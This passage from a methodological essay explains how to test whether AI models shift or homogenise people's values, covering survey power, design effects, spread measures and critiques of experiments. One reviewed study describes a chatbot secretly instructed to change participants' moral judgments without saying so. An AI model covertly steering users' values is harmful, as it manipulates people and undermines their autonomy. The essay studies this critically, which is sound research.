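| Drift before AI | (0.02, 0.04) | 1.000 | 10% |
| Excess | (0, 0.01) | 0.894 | 2% |

Most of the population's shift toward the model's values came from an earlier trend. The population closed 12% of the gap, but it would have closed 10% if that trend had simply continued.

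The excess still has a high cosine because the cosine ignores size, but a high cosine means little when the movement is this small. If sampling error had lowered the population's first coordinate by 0.015, the excess would have been (−0.015, 0.01) and the cosine would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.12. Researchers should therefore report the share of the gap closed, with its margin of error, alongside the cosine.

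A population's values are quite likely to be moving towards those the models express already, whether or not AI is affecting them. Most of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues examined were moving towards secular and self-expression values long before ChatGPT. *Calibrated to Whom?* reviews studies that repeatedly find models' answers resemble those of the United States and other Western countries, many of which already lean strongly towards these values. University education or foreign television could move a population in the same direction, and AI-completed questionnaires could make it appear to move without anyone's values changing.

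Daryani and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested whether models could estimate how countries had moved. The models' estimated movements matched the real ones well, with median cosines between 0.71 and 0.89, but a model could score well by moving every country in the usual direction. So the researchers shuffled each model's steps between periods, comparing, for instance, its step for 2005 to 2012 with the country's actual movement from 2012 to 2017. Only Gemini did better in every version of the test with its steps in the right order than with them shuffled. Claude's advantage from the right order was barely distinguishable from zero in the main version and disappeared in another.

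Researchers testing for an AI effect could borrow this idea by calculating the cosine between the direction to today's models and each of the country's movements before 2022. If the country was already moving towards the models with a cosine of 0.95 between 2012 and 2018, a cosine of 0.997 after 2022 isn't strong evidence of an AI effect.

### Sharper predictions

The most informative values are those on which an AI effect would run against the existing trend. Suppose the importance of tradition has been falling by 0.05 SD between surveys, but models express more respect for tradition than the population does. An AI effect should slow the fall. If tradition fell by only 0.02 SD in the next survey, the old trend could not explain the difference. Something other than AI might, since national trends also reversed before ChatGPT. The case for AI would be stronger if the same slowdown appeared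 in several countries and mainly among people who ask AI for personal advice.

Researchers could also compare populations that use models with different profiles. Suppose two groups start at (0.1, 0.2) and share a drift of (0.02, 0.04). One uses a model at (0.3, 0.6) and the other a model at (0.3, −0.2). If AI moves each group 5% of the way towards its model, the first changes by (0.03, 0.06) and the second by (0.03, 0.02). Subtracting the second change from the first removes the drift and leaves (0, 0.04), a difference only on the axis where the models differ. The effect of a recession or pandemic would also cancel out if it were equal in both groups.

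This comparison has two weaknesses. People may choose a model because it suits the way their values were already changing, so it would be better to study groups whose employer or school chose the model. The models may also be too similar, since models from three companies moved Rahman and colleagues' participants in nearly the same direction.

Using more values makes an accidental match less likely. On a map with two axes, a random movement has a one in four chance of having a cosine above about 0.7 with the predicted direction. With Schwartz's 19 centred values, the chance would be less than one in a thousand if each direction were equally likely. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together.

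### Why the prediction has to come first

A researcher who already knows how values changed can usually find a model profile that fits. She can choose among profiles drawn from questionnaires, story morals or conversations, from Claude or Qwen, and in English or Hindi. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes evidence that prompt wording and answer format can also change a model's results. If ten profiles pointed in unrelated directions on a two-axis map, there would be a 94% chance that at least one had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any given change in values. Real profiles overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the evidence on power and achievement can already be used to support either of two opposite predictions.

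Researchers should therefore publish the prediction before they see the new survey data. It should specify:

- which model versions people used between the surveys, and how much weight each one gets
- which conversations provide the profile, in which languages, and what software labels the values
- which survey questions count, and what baseline drift to subtract
- how large the excess must be, and which results would count against an AI effect

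The weights matter because a model's successor can have a different profile. On Anthropic's scales, Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deference and Opus 4.7 towards caution. A profile of the newest model at the time the survey data come out may describe a model that few respondents had used.

In their study of models, Chetvergov and colleagues decided in advance how much usable data they would need from each of four sets of situations before concluding that a model's ratings and free answers reflected the same values. The ratings and free answers were positively related in all 18 models they could assess, and for 14 of them the relationship was statistically distinguishable from zero. But no model had enough usable data in all four sets, so the researchers did not draw the conclusion.

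Researchers could tailor a prediction made now to fit the European Social Survey and General Social Survey data that are already public. But they still have time to publish predictions for the current waves of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

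## Calculating how large an effect the data could show

A prediction published in advance is of little use if the survey is too small to test it. Before looking at new data, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance (usually 80%) of finding. The joint file of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study can serve as an example. It contains 102 surveys with roughly 1,500 respondents each. Ten countries took part in both studies, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file*, so the other 82 countries have only about 1,500 respondents each.

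### What 1,500 interviews are worth

These 1,500 answers carry less information than 1,500 answers from people chosen independently across the country. Survey teams often interview several people in the same area, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Many teams also interview only one person per household, so someone who lives alone is more likely to be selected than someone who lives with four other adults. Analysts correct for this by giving more weight to answers from people in larger households, which makes the average less precise. The design effect measures the total loss of precision. Dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally precise.

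In its sampling guidelines, the European Social Survey (2022) calculates the design effect by multiplying one number for each problem. For interviews in the same area, the number is

1 + (interviews per area − 1) × similarity,

where similarity is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. With four interviews per area and a similarity of 0.08, this comes to 1 + 3 × 0.08 = 1.24. The guidelines give 1.21 as a typical figure for choosing one person per household. Multiplying the two gives a design effect of 1.5, so 1,500 interviews are worth 1,500 / 1.5 = 1,000 independent answers.

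That design effect is fairly modest. The guidelines give 1.74 for Ireland and 2.32 for a design with 16 interviews per area. At 2.32, 1,500 interviews would be equivalent to about 650 independent answers. A country that draws people directly from a population register, without grouping them by area, can have a design effect of 1. The design effect also differs between questions, because neighbours may be more alike in religion, for example, than in how much they value independence.

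### The smallest shift two surveys could show

Suppose a country runs the survey once before AI spreads and once afterwards, with 1,000 independent answers each time. If individual scores have an SD of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045.

The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the usual rule for finding the minimum detectable effect, multiplying the standard error by 2.8. An estimate normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would push about half of all estimates below that threshold. For 80% of estimates to reach it, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. The minimum detectable effect here is therefore 2.8 × 0.045,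 or about 0.125 SD.

The 0.125 SD is a shift in the average of the whole population. If half the population uses AI and the other half is unaffected, the users must have moved by 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25 SD. That is between half and two-thirds of the short-lived shift that Rahman and colleagues measured during conversations with AI. A smaller group would have to move further. If AI affected only the quarter of adults who have asked it for personal advice, they would have to move by 0.5 SD.

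Researchers can also start from an effect they consider plausible and work out the sample they need. Suppose AI has a lasting effect of 0.05 SD on half the population. The average then moves by 0.025 SD, and each wave needs

2 × (2.8 / 0.025)² ≈ 25,000 independent answers.

Multiplying this sample size by the design effect gives the number of interviews needed, as *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* explains. The country would need about 37,600 interviews per wave, 25 times as many as it has now. Halving either the effect or the share of people exposed would quadruple that number.

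### Which design needs the fewest people

The example so far assumes that values would not have changed without AI. In many countries, values shift by an eighth of an SD in a decade anyway, so a shift of 0.125 SD could easily be baseline drift. With one more survey from before AI, researchers could subtract the earlier trend. If the surveys are equally spaced, the change beyond that trend is the latest change minus the previous one. The middle survey enters both changes, so its error is doubled, and the standard error rises to √(6/1,000) = 0.077. Users' values would then have to shift by 0.43 SD for the surveys to detect the effect.

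Difference-in-differences removes the drift that users and non-users share. With 500 users and 500 non-users in each wave, the standard error is √(4/500) = 0.089, and the minimum detectable effect is again 0.25 SD. This is the effect on users, so it needs no further division.

In repeated cross-sections, however, nobody can tell which respondents in 2017 would later use AI. Researchers would have to compare groups that differ in how likely they are to use it, such as graduates and non-graduates. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other use AI, the comparison shows only 40% of the effect on users. The minimum detectable effect on users therefore rises to 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.63 SD.

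A panel avoids this because researchers can ask the same people later whether they use AI. It is also more precise, because much of the difference between people's answers is the same in both waves and cancels out when researchers subtract one wave from the other. If answers correlate at 0.7 between waves, the variance of each person's change is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. With 500 users and 500 non-users, the standard error is √(0.6/500 + 0.6/500) = 0.049, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.14 SD.

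A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for broad groups of values. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for the four main dimensions of Schwartz's circle. For single values, 0.7 is too high. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2020 and found an average correlation of 0.53 between consecutive waves, one to three years apart. The correlation over all 12 years was not much lower, at 0.44, which suggests that most of the instability was short-term fluctuation. Among millennials the 12-year figure was only 0.34, so a panel loses some of its advantage in the generation where AI use is common.

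The table assumes that half the population uses AI and that sampling is the only source of random error:

| Design | Smallest detectable effect on users, with 1,000 independent answers per wave | Independent answers per wave needed to detect 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Two cross-sections, no drift | 0.25 SD | 25,000 |
| Three cross-sections, subtracting the earlier trend | 0.43 SD | 75,000 |
| Users against non-users, if both waves could identify them | 0.25 SD | 25,000 |
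| Groups with 70% and 30% AI use | 0.63 SD | 157,000 |
| Panel, correlation 0.7 | 0.14 SD | 7,500 |
| Panel, correlation 0.53 | 0.17 SD | 12,000 |

Analysts can detect smaller effects with a panel by subtracting only part of the earlier gap between the groups. *Difference in differences* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, recommends estimating from the data what fraction to subtract. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (2012) finds that in randomised experiments this greatly increases power when answers correlate weakly over time. In the last row of the table, this method would lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.17 to 0.15 SD.

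But the gain is risky here because people choose whether to use AI. Suppose users have always scored 0.2 SD higher on independence than non-users, and AI changes nothing. Subtracting the whole earlier gap correctly gives zero, but subtracting only 53% of it leaves 0.09 SD, which looks like an effect of AI nearly twice as large as the one researchers might be looking for.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

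A country's average also moves from year to year for reasons of its own, such as an election or a terrorist attack. Suppose these swings around the trend have an SD of 0.05. The standard error for two cross-sections becomes

√(2/1,000 + 2 × 0.05²) = 0.084,

and the smallest detectable shift in the average rises from 0.125 to 0.23 SD. With a million independent answers per wave, it would still be 0.20. The extra interviews measure each year's average more precisely, but the swing is part of that average.

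More waves help because temporary ups and downs partly cancel out. With four waves before AI and four after, and ignoring the trend, the detectable shift would halve to 0.12 SD. But the World Values Survey runs only about every five years (*WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022*, 2024), so the fourth wave after 2022 would not come until about 2040 or later. The European Social Survey could complete four waves in under a decade. But because its waves are closer together, a recession could lower scores in two successive rounds, and the second would then add little information.

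Surveying more countries also makes smaller shifts detectable, without the wait. With 50 countries whose swings are unrelated, the smallest detectable shift in their combined average falls to 0.23 / √50 = 0.033 SD. A shock that moves all the countries together, such as a pandemic, would not average out. To attribute a shift to AI, researchers would still need the countries to differ in their exposure to it.

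If exposure differs between countries rather than between individuals, the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of countries, and much less on the number of people in each (Schochet 2021, *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*). Having few countries also makes the standard error uncertain, so the multiplier of 2.8 is too low. For a comparison of six countries with six others, it would be about 3.1.

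Analysts who ignored the swings and treated the 50 countries as 50,000 independent people per wave would calculate a standard error of 0.006 when the true one was 0.012. With no underlying shift, they would still find a significant one about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Schmidt-Catran and Fairbrother (2016), in *The Random Effects in Multilevel Models*, show that researchers who combine surveys from many countries and years usually make an error of this kind. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed a related error by inventing laws at random and testing their "effects" on women's wages in US states. When they ignored the tendency of wages to stay high or low for several years, they found a significant effect for up to 45% of these imaginary laws.

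Comparing AI users with non-users in the same country cancels out changes in values that both groups share. But if young people used AI most, a recession that hit young people hardest would still affect the comparison.

Non-response is another error that does not shrink as samples grow. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) explains that election polls miss by more than their stated margins partly because those margins cover only sampling error. A constant bias would cancel out when comparing waves, but response rates change, and the bias can change with them. Suppose people who answer score 0.5 SD higher on trust than people who don't, and the response rate falls from 60% to 50%. The survey then overstates trust by 0.20 SD in the first wave and 0.25 SD in the second. This 0.05 SD difference is twice the shift that was supposed to be detectable with the 25,000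 answers.

### What a null result rules out

Suppose the two surveys of 1,000 independent answers show a rise of 0.02 SD in the importance of independence, and that drift and swings are negligible. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.11 SD. If half the population uses AI, the effect on users could plausibly be between −0.14 and 0.22 SD. The result is strong evidence against an effect of 0.4 SD, but hardly any evidence against one of 0.05 SD.

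If the true effect on users were 0.05 SD, this design would find a significant result only about 9% of the time. Any significant estimate would also exaggerate the effect, because it would have to correspond to a shift of at least 0.175 SD among users, 3.5 times the true size. About one in 15 significant estimates would point in the wrong direction. Published findings could therefore include a few large, contradictory effects of AI even if the real effect were small and consistent.

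Researchers should publish the minimum detectable effect along with any null result. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) does this for an experiment with only 12 independent groups. Its authors thought standard formulas would overstate their tests' sensitivity, so they simulated data with known effects and counted how often their analysis found them. For one set of effects, none of the simulated sizes was large enough to detect reliably. The same method would suit a values survey with few countries and uneven waves. It could also cover changes in the spread of values, which need a separate calculation.

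### Testing hundreds of items

The first release of the joint file had about 230 variables, according to the European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset*. Suppose an analyst tests 200 of them for a shift in one country. If nothing has changed, about ten will still be significant at the 5% level. Repeating the tests in 50 countries would produce about 500 false positives, and the analyst could select from these to support almost any claim about AI.

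These false alarms can look convincing because they tend to come in groups. A sample that happens to include too many religious people will make prayer, church attendance and the importance of God all appear to rise. An analyst might think the three rises confirm each other, although they all come from the same accident of sampling.

Suppose AI has shifted 20 of the 200 items by 0.05 SD each among users. With 9% power to detect shifts that small, the survey would detect about two of them. It would also produce nine false positives from the other 180 items, so only about one in six significant results would be real.

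The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each p-value must be below 0.025%, and the smallest detectable effect on users rises from 0.25 to 0.40 SD. With five tests, it is 0.31 SD. Researchers who combine the items into one score, weighted by the direction they predicted in advance, need only one test and can still detect an effect of 0.25 SD.

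## Testing whether values are becoming more alike

AI could make people's values more alike without shifting the average. Suppose 100 people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 5, then spend a few years consulting the same AI models, which draw some of those with unusual views towards the middle:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People before | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
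| People after | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 |

The average rating for tradition is 3 both times, so a test for a shift in the average would show no change. Yet half as many people now give tradition the lowest or highest rating.

### How to measure the spread

The simplest measure is the SD ratio, the later SD divided by the earlier one. Here the SD falls from 1.10 to 0.89, so the ratio is 0.82, a fall of 18%.

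Researchers can also track the share of people who hold rare positions, which falls from 20% to 10% in the example. This can reveal losses that barely affect the SD. If 2% of a population hold a view two SDs from the average and all of them adopt the average view, the SD falls by only about 4%, although the original view has disappeared. Researchers should use the first survey to decide which positions are rare and keep the same definition in later surveys.

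Both measures cover one value at a time. To compare whole value profiles, researchers can treat each person as a point in a space with one dimension per value. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measure the diversity of product ideas in three ways that would also work for value profiles. They average the similarity of all pairs, compare each idea with the average of the others, and connect all the ideas in the shortest network to find the average length of its links.

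These measures can give conflicting results. If half a population shared one profile and the other half shared a very different one, the average distance between two people would be large. But almost every link in the network would have zero length, because it would join two people with identical profiles.

### Within countries and between them

When a survey covers several countries, the total variance (the SD squared) is the average variance within countries plus the variance between their averages. Suppose two countries of equal size have average scores of 2 and 4 on some value, and each has an SD of 1. The variance is then 1 within countries and 1 between them, or 2 in total.

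If everyone moves 10% of the way towards a model at 3, the gap between any two people shrinks by 10%. Both parts of the variance fall to 0.9² = 0.81 of their original size, so the SD falls by 10%. The same would happen wherever the model was, as long as everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards it.

AI that adapts to each user could have a different effect. It might draw the two national averages 10% closer together by relying on much the same material everywhere, while strengthening individual leanings so that people end up 10% farther from their own country's average. If it adapted to each country but not to each person, the opposite could happen:

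| | Within countries | Between countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One model for everyone | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| AI that adapts to each person | 1.21 | 0.81 | 2.02 |
| AI that adapts to each country | 0.81 | 1.21 | 2.02 |

An analyst who looked only at the total would almost entirely miss the last two changes, both of which are plausible. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), which tracked how people and chatbots changed each other's positions on controversial topics, warns that chatbots that adapt too readily may reinforce what their users already think. Anthropic found that Claude expresses somewhat different values in different languages.

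### The smallest fall two surveys could show

If answers follow a bell curve, the standard error of an SD, as a fraction of the SD itself, is about 1/√(2n), where n is the number of independent answers. For the ratio between two waves of 1,000, it is

√(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) = 0.032.

Multiplying by 2.8, as before, gives 0.089 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall in the SD of about 8.5%. If a few people hold very extreme positions, the SD is harder to estimate and the figure can rise to about 12%.

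Testing the spread of values can be more sensitive than testing the average when models are close to what most people already think. Suppose a model is 0.5 SD from a population's average and everyone moves 10% of the way towards it. The average shifts by 0.05 SD, which is less than the 0.125 SD that these surveys could detect. But the SD falls by 10%, which they could detect.

In practice, the test is weaker than this suggests. If only half the population uses AI, those users have to move about 18% of the way towards the average for the overall SD to fall by 8.5%. Random error in people's answers also adds variance that AI can't remove. If this error makes up 40% of the variance, people's true values have to become about 15% less spread out before the SD of their answers falls by 8.5%. Rahman and colleagues caution that a study large enough to find a shift in the average can still miss a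 change in spread.

Other designs have different limits, again assuming bell curves:

| Comparison between two waves | Smallest detectable fall in the SD |
|---|---|
| Two cross-sections of 1,000 people | 8.5% |
| Panel of 1,000 people, correlation 0.7 | 6% |
| 500 AI users relative to 500 non-users, in cross-sections | 16% |
| Averages of 50 countries, correlation 0.95 | 12% |

### False signs of convergence

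A fall in the standard deviation (SD) may only mean that answers have piled up at the end of the scale. Suppose 30% of people rate independence 3 out of 5, 40% rate it 4 and 30% rate it 5. If everyone then comes to value it more by the equivalent of one point, those already at 5 can't go higher, so 30% now answer 4 and 70% answer 5. The SD has fallen by 41%, although people's underlying views differ as much as they did before. On a yes-or-no question, the SD depends entirely on the share who say yes, so it adds no information beyond the average. Tests of spread should rely on questions that few people answer at either end of the scale.

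Centred scores can also make people's values look more alike when only their use of the scale has changed. Suppose Lena's centred scores are +2 for security and −2 for achievement, and Tom's are the reverse. A few years later both use a narrower part of the scale, so Lena has +1 and −1 and Tom has −1 and +1. The distance between their profiles has halved, but their priorities are still exactly opposed. Rahman and colleagues therefore separate a profile's direction, which reflects the pattern of someone's priorities, from its magnitude, which reflects how strongly those priorities stand out. People are coming to rank their values alike only if their profiles converge in direction.

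Changes in who responds can have a large effect too. If half the people who rated tradition 1 or 5 in the first example had stopped answering surveys, the SD would have fallen by 14% without anyone changing their mind, and the number of respondents would have dropped by only a tenth. Questionnaires filled in by AI can also reduce the spread.

The spread of answers sometimes falls because people have become less polarized rather than less diverse. Suppose 45 of 100 people answer 1, 45 answer 5, and the other ten are split evenly between 2 and 4. Later, 20 people give each of the five answers. The standard deviation (SD) falls by 26%, but the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers rises from 59% to 80%. This matters in the United States, where American National Election Studies data show that polarization on political issues grew between 1988 and 2024, mainly because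 opposing groups moved apart between 2008 and 2020. If AI brought those groups closer together, the SD would fall, and an analyst might mistake this for a loss of diversity. Reporting the full distribution of answers, or the average link length as well as the average distance between people, would help prevent this mistake.

### Values were diverging before AI

National values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, with 27 of 40 values diverging in World Values Survey data from 76 countries. The standard deviation of national averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%.

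The gap in values widened mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it widened most on tolerance and self-expression. Countries in the same region became more alike. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, growing in some and shrinking in others.

The divergence was also slowing well before ChatGPT. Among 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not differ significantly in spread between the 2000s and the 2010s. So if national values stop diverging after 2022, that will not be evidence of an AI effect. A clear narrowing would be more informative, especially on tolerance. If people everywhere moved the same fraction of the way towards the values of the same AI models, the countries farthest from those values would move most, and differences between countries would shrink.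 Researchers would need to compare the same countries each time, because the variance between countries also changes when countries join or leave the survey.

### AI makes writing and ideas more alike

Most of the evidence on AI and convergence concerns what people write or invent. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that models favour common patterns because they are trained to predict likely text, and that people may absorb those patterns as they come to rely on the same few models. But it also points out that there are no long-term studies of how sustained use affects the way people think.

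Models give different people much the same replies. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people discussing the same dilemma wrote fairly different messages, with an average similarity of 0.49 to 0.56, where 1 means the closest match in meaning. The replies they received from any one model had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.90.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas from students for products costing under $50 with 200 from GPT-4. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas, 0.41 among GPT-4's, and 0.43 when GPT-4 had seen examples first. When a model reworded all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so most of it came from the ideas and not the style. AI's ideas were also less diverse in data from three earlier studies. Newer models produced more diverse ideas, though still less diverse than people's, and combining ideas from different companies' models increased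 diversity.

These results describe what AI produces on its own. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most research on the subject compares purely AI-written with purely human text, although much of what people now write is a mixture. Some experiments have studied people working with AI. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that offering writers story ideas from a model made each story more creative but the stories more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six such experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 SD (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The effect varied widely between experiments, and leaving out one outlier reduced it to 0.66 SD.

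The effect also depends on how AI helps. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an AI that asked people questions broadened the range of their ideas. An AI that made suggestions narrowed the range in the first experiment but not in the second, where people were inventing products.

The study closest to the question of national values is *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. AI made writing more alike within each country, but it increased the similarity between Indian and American texts more, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54. It also moved Indians' writing towards the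 way Americans wrote without AI (0.22 SD) more than it moved Americans' writing towards Indians' (0.12 SD). A classifier correctly identified which country an email came from 83% of the time without AI and 60% of the time with it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rise in similarity as if their 6,960 pairs of texts were independent. But only 118 people wrote the texts, so the result is less certain than it appears. Part of the rise also comes directly from the model's suggestions, which supplied about half the text in the Indian participants' essays.

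### Similar writing, different values

Someone may accept a suggestion because it is convenient. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians with AI wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it. Even if that difference was not due to chance, those three may still prefer biryani. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a short values questionnaire after the writing tasks, but they used it to confirm that Indians and Americans differed, not to test whether AI had made their values more alike.

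Texts can become more alike in style without becoming more alike in content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, AI made writing styles more similar but left the overall meaning unchanged. People can also produce similar things while thinking differently. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments, unrelated to AI help, in which large groups that had no contact with each other invented similar category systems, even though their members had quite varied preferences and associations.

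Some evidence suggests that people's ideas can remain more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users' ideas grew more alike and remained so when they worked without it, including 30 days after the experiment. Their extra creativity had vanished by then. But the group was small, and people can remember ChatGPT's ideas without sharing its priorities.

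The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to testing whether AI makes people's values more alike. It detected no convergence in the direction of people's priorities, but it had only 50 people in each group. Researchers could run a more sensitive experiment by giving a random half of participants access to AI for several months, then asking everyone to complete a values questionnaire without it. They would need about 3,000 people in each group to detect a 5% smaller spread of answers among those with access.

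## Running experiments on AI use and values

People who use AI have chosen to, so a survey can't easily separate AI's effect on them from whatever led them to use it. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who uses AI, so the groups differ only by chance in age, education and everything else that might affect values. Most experiments so far have lasted minutes and measured opinions on a single issue. Two came closer to measuring values, and their results seem to conflict on whether the effect lasts.

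### Talking through someone else's dilemma

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from people asking for advice online. One person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city they lived in. Another wanted to move out of the family home, where he provided most of the care for a younger sibling. After each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and filled in a third of the PVQ-RR, so nobody saw the same item twice.

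The groups' tasks differed only at the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The main outcome was personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the readers, ChatGPT users shifted towards personal focus by 0.51 SD, Claude users by 0.46 SD and Gemini users by 0.37 SD. Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but uncentred scores barely moved, so participants didn't report caring much less about other people.

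The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measured the effect of talking to AI compared with reading AI-written text. It doesn't show how either group would have compared with people who did neither. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may be due to the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma.

After the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the differences between the AI groups and the control group were close to zero. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the AI groups moved back. The rest closed because the control group had been drifting towards personal focus throughout, perhaps because the dilemmas encouraged it. Without a control group, the researchers would have concluded that part of the effect lasted.

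The "close to zero" result is also imprecise, because with 50 people per group, each comparison had a margin of error of about ±0.3 SD. The experiment shows that most of the shift disappeared within one task, but it could easily have missed a lasting effect of 0.1 SD.

The three models moved people in nearly the same direction without making their priorities more alike, which is possible because a shift that everyone shares leaves the differences between them unchanged. By the last dilemma, the spread of whole value profiles had shrunk by 27% relative to the control group, but only because people differed less in how strongly their priorities stood out. The spread in the direction of their profiles, which reflects how they rank their values, changed by only 5%, well within the range of chance. Participants' advice did not become more alike either, although each person's advice resembled their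 own conversation more than someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

### A chatbot told to change people's judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments. In the ​study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.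 Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The effects seem to last and to grow. However, which way the chatbot argued depended on each person's first rating. It argued for leniency if they rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they rated it below 5, so it always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where many of their ratings would have moved anyway.

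This tendency is called regression to the mean. Someone who usually rates the manager's behaviour a 6 might give it a 7 one day and a 5 another. If they happen to start with a 7, their next rating will probably be lower, whatever a chatbot says in between. This doesn't show up in the average for the neutral chats, because high ratings that drift down cancel out low ratings that drift up.

The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. It divides each change in a rating by the initial rating. After persuasive chats, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, while after neutral chats only a rise does. Suppose that in both conditions one rating rises from 3 to 4 and another falls from 7 to 6, and that the persuasive chatbot argued for both changes. The persuasive chats score (1/3 + 1/7) / 2 = 0.24 and the neutral chats (1/3 − 1/7) / 2 = 0.10. The persuasive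 chatbot appears more than twice as effective, although the ratings moved identically.

To address this problem, Teng and colleagues split the neutral-chat acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Five minutes later, ratings had changed significantly for the acts the chatbot had argued about, but not for either set of neutral-chat acts. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

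Their evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the high-rated neutral acts fell significantly, while ratings of the acts on which the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that persuasion lasted and regression can't explain it. But if the untouched ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the difference between them was shrinking. Here are the measured averages for leniency next to made-up ones for comparable neutral acts:

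| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Comparable neutral acts (invented) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Effect of the chatbot | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The persuaded ratings never recover, but more than half of the effect disappears. To find out how much remained, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both sets of acts, and they do not report that comparison. They could have avoided the problem by choosing at random which way the chatbot argued. Regression to the mean would then have affected both directions equally and cancelled out.

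### Why one effect faded and the other seemed to last

Even if part of the effect in Hong Kong did last, the two experiments wouldn't contradict each other, because they differed in almost everything that might matter:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Help people think, recommend nothing | Move the person's rating |
| What people considered later | A new dilemma | The same acts |
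| Outcome | Priorities among broad values | How immoral one act is |
| Last measurement | One task later, in the same session | Two weeks later |

A model's instructions make a large difference to how much it changes users' opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 US adults discuss policy proposals with AI models for three minutes and then support or oppose the proposals. They told some models to argue for a randomly assigned side and let others behave naturally. Arguing a side moved people's stances by about 10 percentage points more than natural conversation, which had no detectable effect. But participants gave their stances straight after talking, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

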